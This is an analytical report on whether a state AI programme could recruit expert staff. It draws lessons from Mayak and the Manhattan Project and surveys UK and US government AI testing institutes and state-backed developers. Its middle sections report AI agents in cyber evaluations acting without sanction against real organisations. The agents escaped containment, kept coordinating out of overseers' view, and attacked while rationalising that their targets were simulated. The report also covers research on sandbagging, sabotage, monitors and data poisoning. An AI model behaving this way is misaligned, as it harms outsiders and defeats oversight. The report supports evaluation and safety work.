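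The plutonium came from Mayak, a secret complex in the Ural mountains whose first reactor started in June 1948. The most detailed account of its early years is *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (2010) by Mira Kosenko, a physician who treated people exposed to its radiation. According to Kosenko, the plant at first limited workers to 15 roentgens a year, or roughly 150 millisieverts (mSv). Today, international guidance recommends an average of no more than 20 mSv a year for radiation workers.

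Many workers received far more than the plant's own limit. *Mayak Health Report* (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli, 2008), a study for Norway's radiation authority, gives an average of 936 mSv for workers at the reactor plant in 1949, about six times the limit. At the plant that extracted the plutonium, the average was over 700 mSv a year from 1949 to 1953. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* gives a lower figure for the whole workforce, around 200 mSv or more a year until 1953, still above the limit. It also reports that workers had no individual breathing protection against plutonium dust between 1949 and 1958.

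Alexandr Aliev, who worked in the extraction plant, received 668 roentgens in six months, more than 40 times the annual limit. He developed a blood disease and died less than three years after he started work there.

The plant also put its waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream drank from. The plan allowed 10 curies of radioactivity a day, but the plant released about 4,300. Kosenko mentions unofficial releases of up to 100,000 curies a day. These must have been brief, because she puts the total for 1949 to 1951 at almost 3 million curies. Standring and colleagues give a very similar total, and date 98% of it to the two years from December 1949.

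Between 23,500 and 28,000 people lived along the Techa River, depending on the count. The authorities moved about 7,500 of them from 1953 onwards, after these residents had received most of their radiation dose. The U.S. Department of Energy (2020) reported preliminary results indicating that people along the river had higher risks of leukaemia and solid cancers. In 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded, and the authorities evacuated another 10,200 people.

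### Ignorance and indifference at Mayak

Several medical papers attribute these doses to a lack of knowledge. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* refers to "inadequate knowledge of the radioactive materials", and *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* cites both poor equipment and ignorance of how radiation affects the body. These are brief remarks in papers about measuring doses, and neither investigates what the managers knew.

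Some of the ignorance was real. Scientists knew much less about radioactive material inside the body than about radiation from outside it. In one workshop, staff who were short of chairs sat on containers of plutonium concentrate. When labourers became sick after digging a trench in contaminated ground, medical staff treated them for food poisoning and sent them back. A former director of the extraction plant later wrote that people had tolerated its early design faults out of ignorance rather than negligence.

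But the country's leaders knew that large doses of external radiation could kill. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, told them after starting an experimental reactor in December 1946 that its radiation was exceptionally hazardous. Tests on mice, rats and dogs had killed every animal, some at once. This was 18 months before the first reactor at Mayak started. The authorities adopted general safety rules in 1948 and gave workers film badges to measure their doses, according to Standring and colleagues.

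In January 1949, corrosion forced the reactor to stop. Security chief Lavrenti Beria, Kurchatov and two other officials chose to save the uranium inside it, knowing that this would overexpose the staff to radiation. Men on the site, including thousands of prisoners, took out 39,000 pieces, which workers sorted and reprocessed by hand. Kurchatov helped to inspect the pieces himself and, according to the chief engineer, might have died if he had stayed until the work was finished.

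The rotation of the soldiers is even clearer evidence that whoever planned it understood the work was harmful. A former worker recalled that the soldiers cleaned up radioactive spills for 10 to 20 minutes at a time and received about 5 roentgens on each visit. After three months and about 45 roentgens, new soldiers replaced them. A construction worker remembered spending an hour or more in places where the regular operators stayed for a minute.

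Managers also knew that villages along the Techa had few wells and took their drinking water from the river. When Kosenko later asked some operators why they had released the waste anyway, they told her they had hoped the river would dilute it. They took no measurements to check until July 1951, about two and a half years after the releases began. Officials then banned people from using the river but kept the orders secret, and told villagers that the water contained bacteria.

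Kosenko relies heavily on memoirs and interviews from decades later, and she plainly sympathises with her patients. But her account is consistent with the Norwegian dose figures on the main point, that the plant greatly exceeded its own limits for years. Ignorance probably explains much of the early harm from inhaled plutonium. The decision to empty the reactor by hand and the failure to dig wells look much more like indifference under pressure from Moscow.

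Secrecy made both problems worse. Doctors at Mayak did not have access to their patients' radiation doses until 1954. The state also had researchers studying the biological effects of radiation at Laboratory B, elsewhere in the southern Urals, but some were political prisoners or interned Germans who had no power to stop a reactor.

Fear of superiors also caused accidents. In 1953 a shift supervisor named Alexandr Karatygin combined two batches of plutonium solution in a container, not knowing that it already held several litres. This set off a chain reaction, and doctors had to amputate both his legs. An unnamed official cited by Kosenko said that middle managers kept an unrecorded reserve of solution to protect themselves if some went missing.

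An AI programme might do better at first, because its managers could hire people who knew the subject and give them written safety limits. But Mayak also had safety limits, and when they interfered with production, managers raised them, ignored them or gave the work to people the limits did not protect. More experts would have helped with inhaled plutonium, but the people along the Techa needed someone with the power to stop the releases.

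### How the Manhattan Project recruited its scientists

The American programme had both expertise and money, but only after a slow start. President Roosevelt supported research on a bomb from 1939, but Ord describes the committee that ran it as badly managed and short of resources. The committee's head received an important British report and filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working for the British, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded leading American physicists to press for a larger effort. The United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

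Situational Awareness predicts that a government AI project will begin once most leading scientists agree that AGI is near, as the Manhattan Project followed a change of opinion among physicists. Oliphant's visit suggests that agreement among experts may not be enough, because an official who does not understand a warning can set it aside.

Much of the Manhattan Project's recruiting depended on the war. Many physicists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and those who had fled Europe had personal reasons to prevent it. The government also controlled scarce materials and could draft technically trained young men and send them to Los Alamos as soldiers. At its peak, the project employed about one in every thousand Americans.

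Foreign scientists worked at the centre of the project. Enrico Fermi, an Italian, led the team that built the first reactor in 1942 and became an American citizen only in 1944. Britain sent its own scientists, including refugees from Germany and Austria. Officials could also set aside security concerns about people they needed. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered that Robert Oppenheimer, its scientific director, be cleared over the objections of security officers. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* notes that the government trusted its scientists' technical judgement while continually spying on them because of their politics.

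Famous recruits attracted others. *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a physicist, lists Bethe, Fermi, Teller, Weisskopf, Serber and Feynman among the senior staff at Los Alamos. Young physicists who joined could work with many of the best people in the field, and they had few comparable alternatives as war work took over their universities. The University of California operated the laboratory, so the scientists remained civilians.

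### What expertise did for safety

The best-known safety question was whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Edward Teller raised it at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Nautilus reports that Bethe later said, "I didn't believe it from the first minute". But Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who led the project's reactor research.

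Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. They compared the energy the reaction would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses were greater, the reaction would die out. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that made disaster look more likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrower at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to that level.

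The scientists had worked through the question before the first test, but the report dates from 1946, after the test. Its conclusion was less confident than the calculation might suggest. The scientists called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

According to an often-repeated story, the project would have stopped if the chance of disaster had exceeded three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the story to an article by the novelist Pearl Buck. When a radiation physicist revived the figure in 1975, Bethe published a rebuttal. Whether or not anyone set such a limit, the scientists assessed the risk themselves, and Groves had no way to check their assessment. Hours before the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before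 the Dawn* (2021) reports that Groves was displeased at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

In this case, experts identified a catastrophic risk early and showed that it was very small. They could do this because they understood the physics well enough to calculate an upper limit on the danger. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory for a highly capable AI system. A bomb also does not act on its own, and one that fails usually does nothing, whereas an AI system with a serious fault might continue to work well and take harmful actions that nobody had ordered. The atomic scientists' success may therefore lead readers to overestimate how much safer a state AI programme would become by hiring the best people.

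Experts made serious mistakes even where the physics was familiar. In 1954 a Los Alamos design tested at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Two Los Alamos scientists also died in criticality accidents, in which nuclear material starts an unintended chain reaction and releases a burst of radiation. Harry Daghlian was working alone at night in August 1945, against safety rules, when he dropped a block of metal onto a plutonium core. Louis Slotin had a fatal accident with the same core in May 1946 while demonstrating an experiment to colleagues by hand. Slotin was one of the most experienced people in the world at these experiments, and Fermi had reportedly warned him that the work would kill him. The laboratory switched to remote control only after his death.

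Both accidents happened after the first test, and Slotin's came nine months after Japan's surrender, so wartime pressure is at most a partial explanation. These men knew the danger but had become used to it. Excellent researchers in a state AI programme could also become used to the danger of a risky kind of experiment if they had run it many times without harm.

Workers at Hanford, the American plutonium plant, were much safer than those at Mayak. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that average doses were substantially larger at Mayak. The United States had employed radiation health specialists from 1942, but it also had more money and did not use prisoners to clean up spills. American expertise did not always protect the public. In December 1949, Hanford released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area in a secret experiment.

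### Which recruiting conditions hold for AI

Few of the conditions that brought physicists to Los Alamos exist for AI in late 2026.

| Manhattan Project | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The country was at war, and many scientists feared a German bomb | The United States competes with China, but researchers disagree about whether to race |
| The government could draft technical staff and control scarce materials | It can compel companies to take priority orders, but cannot stop researchers from resigning |
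| Refugees and British scientists worked on secret research | Clearance rules normally exclude foreigners |
| The project offered the best colleagues and equipment | The frontier labs already have both |
| Most recruits came from universities | Most would come from companies that pay several times a federal salary |

The rule on foreigners would be among the easiest to change, because it rests largely on an executive order that a president could amend. The Manhattan Project suggests that changing it could be worth the security risk, but also shows that the risk is real. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British group, passed secrets to the Soviet Union, as did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York. A rule that admitted only citizens would have excluded Fuchs and many of the project's best scientists, but not Hall.

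The labs' prestige is harder to overcome. In 1943, the government made Los Alamos the most exciting place for a physicist to work. A new government AI laboratory would have to compete with companies that already have stronger models and more experienced colleagues. A consortium or a contract with a lab would avoid this problem by bringing in whole teams. This would be closer to the Manhattan Project's use of the University of California and industrial companies than to a laboratory staffed by civil servants.

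A war or a frightening AI accident could change researchers' attitudes quickly, but the effect might not last. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Most of his colleagues stayed until the end of the war, but by early 1946 Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi had gone back to universities. An AI programme would need its experts for longer, because someone would have to monitor the system for as long as it was in use.

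## Government AI testing institutes in operation

Britain and the United States employ experts to examine frontier models, though far fewer than a state programme would need. Each government founded its testing institute in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed the American one CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in the second half of 2026. Both institutes compete with the labs for a small group of specialists, and neither can order a company to change a model. By late 2026, Britain's AISI had a large technical staff and the prime minister's attention, while CAISSI had no permanent director and had largely stopped publishing its results.

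### How AISI hired its staff

AISI had support at the top of government from the start. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads.

AISI's chair wrote in a progress report (AISI, 2024) that the science department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Another 23 started work between October 2023 and February 2024, AISI reported at the time, and by May 2024 the technical team had more than 30 researchers. By comparison, the US Tech Force had 10 people at work after its first five months.

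Flexible hiring rules probably helped AISI recruit technical staff. British civil servants normally have to be hired through fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, can allow exceptions. It supported urgent recruitment of specialists for AISI as a government priority. An exception lets managers approach people they already want and appoint them quickly. It doesn't raise salaries, but AISI pays its technical staff a special allowance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

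Several early AISI recruits were well known in the field. Geoffrey Irving, a former lab researcher, became a research director and later chief scientist. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became chief technology officer. AISI also hired academics such as Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, and opened an office in San Francisco, close to many of the labs' staff. In October 2024, Irving published an essay on why other technical people should join him.

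AISI's leadership has changed several times, but without the abrupt dismissals seen in Washington. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Leung, who also advised the prime minister, became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's current directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

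On 30 November Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported AISI's view that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and might not work on more powerful systems. The institute's experts can evidently get the government to listen, but it is too early to tell whether their advice will change what it does.

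### AISI's technical work

AISI says it builds and runs tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well they act on their own, how easily users can defeat their safeguards, and how they affect society. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

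Some of AISI's work requires the alignment expertise that a state programme would need most. In 2025 it compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging by using an auditing game, in which one team hides a fault in a model and another tries to find it. In 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and examined how well frontier companies' internal monitors catch misbehaving models. AISI also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, which it runs with partners. By February 2026 the fund had raised £27 million and announced grants for 60 projects.

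The best public evidence of the institutes' staff's skill comes from the documents companies publish with new models. Transformer found that those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This is a rough comparison, because the companies choose what to list and CAISI may have reported faults privately. But AISI found vulnerabilities that the labs' own experts had missed, so it must have some people of comparable ability.

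### The two budgets

Published comparisons of the two budgets seem inconsistent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer wrote earlier in the year that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding.

The difference comes mostly from how the sources count US funding. The Associated Press counts only what Congress appropriates each year. Transformer and IFP also count a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so it added about $5 million a year.

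| Source | American funding | British funding as a multiple | Implied British budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | $10 million | About 8 | About $80 million |
| Transformer | $15 million | Almost 6 | Just under $90 million |

Both comparisons therefore put AISI's budget at about $80–90 million. The lower American figure is now the better one, because the loan period ended with fiscal year 2026 on 30 September. The president requested $27 million for the centre for fiscal year 2027, including $16 million for faster testing of frontier models and more work on foreign ones. But five weeks into that fiscal year, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million.

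Congress has considered larger sums. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million, but opposition to an unrelated provision made it very unlikely to pass in that Congress. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. Even if it passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

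IFP estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to it. About $25 million would pay for developing tests and standards, $14 million for running tests and following AI progress, $10 million for sharing the results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing outside expertise into government. The remaining $32 million or so would cover managers, support staff, contractors, computing and other overheads. A minimal version, at $26 million, could run basic tests but would have little capacity to work with companies or foreign governments. The president's request was close to this minimum.

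IFP's full estimate nearly matches AISI's budget, but IFP used AISI's staffing as one of its guides, so the match isn't independent confirmation. IFP also calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That looks too high, because American federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, which would make the equivalent of AISI's budget about $350 million.

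AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, according to Transformer. With almost six times the money, it could spend up to nearly twice as much per employee, though some of the money goes to outside researchers as grants.

### The American centre in 2026

CAISI had capable staff but was short of money, and its worst problems in 2026 were political. Transformer reported that many people thought it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety.

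In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's director. Within days the government replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has been acting director since.

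The centre also became less open. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to allow publication again where possible. Budd noted that an executive order of 2 June had told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of testing models' cyber abilities. CAISI might otherwise have done this work in public.

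The halt was partial. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and AISI's website lists a joint British and American assessment in July of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Officials may have been more willing to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models than those of American ones.

CAISI's experts also had little influence over the government's most important decisions about AI. In 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. In the Anthropic case, Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it only days before it went offline. Transformer found that the treasury secretary, the president's chief of staff and other people close to Trump had far more influence.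 Good technical advice was available inside the government, but the officials making the decision had no duty to use it.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and money.

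Experts whom officials ignored at the Commerce Department might be listened to at the White House, where officials make the main decisions on AI. But companies and the public might have less reason to trust the experts' findings, and a small centre would have three fewer senior people overseeing its ordinary work.

### How far money and hiring rules close the gap

AISI's growth is good evidence that a government can build a strong testing team on government pay. AISI had more money, faster hiring and the support of successive prime ministers at the same time, so it is harder to tell which was responsible. CAISI attracted Christiano and other excellent people with much less money, which suggests that funding affects how many experts a government can employ more than how good the best ones are.

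The numbers are still very small compared with a frontier lab's. At the rate Anthropic spent on staff in the third quarter of 2026, AISI's annual budget would last less than five days. A government could afford many institutes of this size, though it might have to pay later recruits more.

Burns's removal is more discouraging than an unfilled vacancy. He had experience at two frontier labs and was willing to work for the government, so pay had not kept him out. The next researcher the centre offers a job has to consider whether a political dispute involving a former employer could end it within a week. Transformer suggests that giving the centre a permanent basis in law might help it attract talent. That could make the centre harder to abolish, but it couldn't make senior officials follow the centre's advice.

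AISI also has political weaknesses. It has no legal power to obtain models and depends on the companies' goodwill. In September Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time by releasing Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). This may be partly because AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests that summer. Later that month the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request was enough to interrupt AISI's work, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it regained access after 17 days.

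A state programme would easily get access to its own model. But like CAISI, it could still employ people who understood the danger while others decided what to do about it.

### The incident at AISI in July 2026

In May 2026 Leung told a journalist that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her awake at night. Two months later, AISI's procedures turned out to have fallen behind the models it was testing.

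AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation in which AI agents (models that use software tools and work through many steps on their own) tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The most serious attempts failed and AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

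The problem was much more common with Anthropic's Mythos 5 than with the other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the remaining five models. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent, as some agents came across what earlier ones had left behind.

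The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began investigating within minutes, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert. AISI cut off all users' access to the models later that day and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. On 4 August, AISI published an account of the incident with a 35-page technical report. It also contacted the people and organisations affected, and planned an independent review by METR.

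Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, so the activity went unnoticed for about three days, until general security monitoring, which AISI had not designed for evaluations, caught it. The response was quick once someone noticed the problem.

AISI named several causes. The agents pursued their goal persistently, and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the task, although agents also did so in some runs with correct instructions. Staff had not warned the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need a warning. Staff had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents open internet access, to test what a capable attacker could do with the models.

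The most revealing cause was an outdated decision to allow open internet access. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. It also knew that agents misbehave, having published a test in March of whether they could escape from isolated computers and a study on 21 July of cheating in its own cyber evaluations. Its staff had the relevant knowledge but kept to a familiar procedure.

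AISI then stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the NCSC, before resuming most of its work around the end of September. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned that detecting problems afterwards would not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The delay probably reduced risk, because AISI used the time to fix known faults.

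It also investigated the model in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreating the evaluation in simulation and examining the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

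Few government bodies could have done the study in AISI (2026). It treats the model's alignment and the security of the test as separate problems, because a test environment should prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute's skill in studying alignment evidently did not prevent a security problem in its own test.

### Comparable incidents at the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar failures within two weeks of AISI's report. All dates in the table except AISI's own come from iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

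| Organisation | How agents reached outside systems | What happened next | Disclosure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They found a way out of containment | The company rebuilt a system the agents had misused, but they resumed | 21 July |
| Anthropic | A misconfiguration connected them to the internet by mistake | The company searched past transcripts and found no other cases as serious | 30 July |
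| AISI | Staff allowed internet access deliberately | Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert | 4 August |

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI agents involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face had coordinated through an internal company system for weeks. It also describes a case at Meta in which a testing error gave a model internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company. Anthropic first disclosed three incidents and later counted four. All four happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, according to Anthropic, so hiring a private specialist to design the tests did not prevent them.

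Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that these incidents had different origins but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment reasonable practice but agreed that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

OpenAI disclosed its incident four days before the first unsanctioned action in AISI's tests, so AISI had a public warning that agents could attack outsiders during an evaluation. This counts against AISI, which was already running, or about to run, a test with open internet access and no live monitoring. However, AISI's first attempt to stop its agents worked, whereas OpenAI's agents resumed after the company thought it had dealt with the problem. AISI also published a frank account of its mistakes within a week of discovering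 them.

The raw numbers don't show which organisation was more careful. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, while Anthropic found four incidents after using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts. But AISI's runs all used one difficult challenge with internet access, and most of Anthropic's transcripts probably came from much less risky work. The counts also include only incidents that each organisation found and disclosed. In September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, what rules existed for reporting such incidents and whether they were adequate.

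These incidents therefore do not show that a state body was more or less careful than the labs. AISI described its test settings as common practice in the field, and some of its senior staff came from the labs, so it is not surprising that it shared their habits. Recruiting lab researchers can give a government the labs' level of skill, but those researchers may also overlook the same risks the labs do. The models' misbehaviour is also partly a failure of the companies that trained them.

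AISI was less open with Parliament than with the public. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that it had asked in July to meet the institute and received no confirmation until that week.

### Testing models and building them

AISI's record is much better evidence that a government could staff a review team than that it could train a frontier model safely. A tester receives a finished model and looks for faults. A builder also has to choose the training data and rewards, notice odd results during training, and correct a fault without teaching the model to hide it. Someone could be very good at testing models without having built one. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now appear earlier, during development, so a body that tests models just before release may miss them.

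The work also differs greatly in scale. Under IFP's proportions, an American testing centre with an $84 million budget would spend less than $6 million on computing. A frontier training programme would spend billions and need specialists to keep its enormous computing systems running, a skill a testing institute has little need for.

Pausing is also easier for a tester than for a developer. When AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, nobody lost a half-trained model or fell behind a foreign rival. The head of a state programme building AI who wanted to pause for two months would have to explain the delay to politicians who had paid for the system and wanted it quickly. AISI's willingness to pause is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the same people would behave under that pressure.

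AISI also has less reason to hide bad results than officials in a state programme would, because it gains nothing if a company's model passes, while those officials would be assessing a system they had built. AISI could publish its own mistakes because the evaluation was not a military secret, but a state programme's assessments would probably be classified. The American centre may give a better indication of how open a state programme would be, since it could no longer publish most of its findings once the White House took a closer interest in them.

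## State-run and state-backed AI developers and their safety work

Some public bodies train AI models, so they are a closer comparison for a state programme than testing institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart. These developers include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, the Swiss institutions behind the Apertus model, and the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. None leads the field, and some are much further behind than others.

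### Shanghai AI Laboratory

MERICS, a German institute that studies China, wrote in its *Profile* of the laboratory that the lab attracts world-leading researchers and has excellent resources. Its director, Zhou Bowen, previously worked on IBM's Watson and ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com. MERICS thought the European Commission's AI Office lacked the technical depth of institutions like this one.

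In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific work with one trillion parameters. It contains 512 specialised sub-networks but uses only eight at a time, or about 22 billion parameters, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) claims that the model is among the best open models in general ability and beats companies' closed models at specialised scientific tasks. These are the laboratory's own comparisons, so its distance from the frontier is uncertain. But the developers made the model four times the size of its predecessor while losing only about 20% in training efficiency, which suggests that they are good engineers.

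The laboratory also relied on models from Alibaba, a private company. It had built the new model's predecessor, Intern-S1, on a language model that Alibaba had released openly, and it captioned some of the new model's training images with software based on another Alibaba model. A state developer can save a lot of time this way, but it learns less than it would by training a model from scratch, and it has to wait for companies to release their models.

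The laboratory does substantial safety research. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's tests of models in seven areas of risk, including biological and chemical tests carried out by Concordia.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the work in five areas, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. In one experiment, training data containing only 1–5% flawed examples was enough to make models dishonest about unrelated subjects. The researchers also found that reminding AI agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits they had picked up while working. This kind of research is close to what a state programme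 would need, but few government bodies could do it.

However, all 13 models in the update came from other developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The researchers stopped adding models on 31 January 2026, which explains why the update omits Intern-S1-Pro, released four days later, but not why it omits Intern-S1, which had been available since the previous July. The update is good evidence that a state-backed laboratory can employ skilled evaluators, but it does not show how the laboratory treats faults in its own models.

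### Recruitment by Chinese state institutes

Chinese state institutes recruit from industry and abroad. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 summer campaign was open to candidates worldwide and sought specialists in trustworthy AI, among other fields (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent*, 2025). At SAIS, another Shanghai institute, the team's average age is 33. About 40% have extensive engineering experience at leading technology companies, and 31% came from overseas universities and top AI laboratories (Shanghai Municipal Government, *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai*, 2026). SAIS attracts them partly with computing power and research freedom.

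These figures come from the city that promotes the institutes. They do not include salaries or show whether the recruits turned down better offers, so it is unclear whether private Chinese companies outbid the state for the best researchers. Private companies can offer shares, however, which probably gives them the same advantage that American labs have.

The state can also invest in researchers it doesn't employ. The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* reports that Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, founded a private company with the Shanghai government as an investor. Many other senior researchers have left large labs, and a surge of investment in Chinese AI start-ups gives them alternatives to a state job.

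There is even less public evidence on how well the Chinese military recruits AI researchers. The civilian institutes are a poor guide, because they can offer publication and international contacts that secret work usually rules out. The military can also buy AI from companies and universities, so if it recruits badly, it may still get capable systems but have few people who can tell whether those systems are safe.

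### Abu Dhabi and Switzerland

TII belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, which pledged $300 million in 2024 to a foundation supporting TII's Falcon models. In 2023, Falcon 180B was one of the largest open models. Falcon-H1R, released in January 2026, has only seven billion parameters. TII designed it to reason well with little computing power, so its size does not necessarily mean that TII can no longer build a large model.

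*Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports a large but simple safety test. TII gave the model 81,970 prompts from public collections, many designed to provoke harmful answers, and used software from Meta to judge whether the responses were safe. The model scored about 98%, which would mean roughly 1,500 unsafe responses if every prompt counted equally. TII also checked the model's written reasoning, which the software flagged as unsafe more often than the final answers.

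This kind of test measures how often a model produces text that another model classifies as harmful. It does not measure whether the tested model deceives its developers or hides its abilities. Staff with little alignment expertise could run it, since other organisations had already written the prompts and built the judge model. For such a small model, that may be a reasonable amount of testing.

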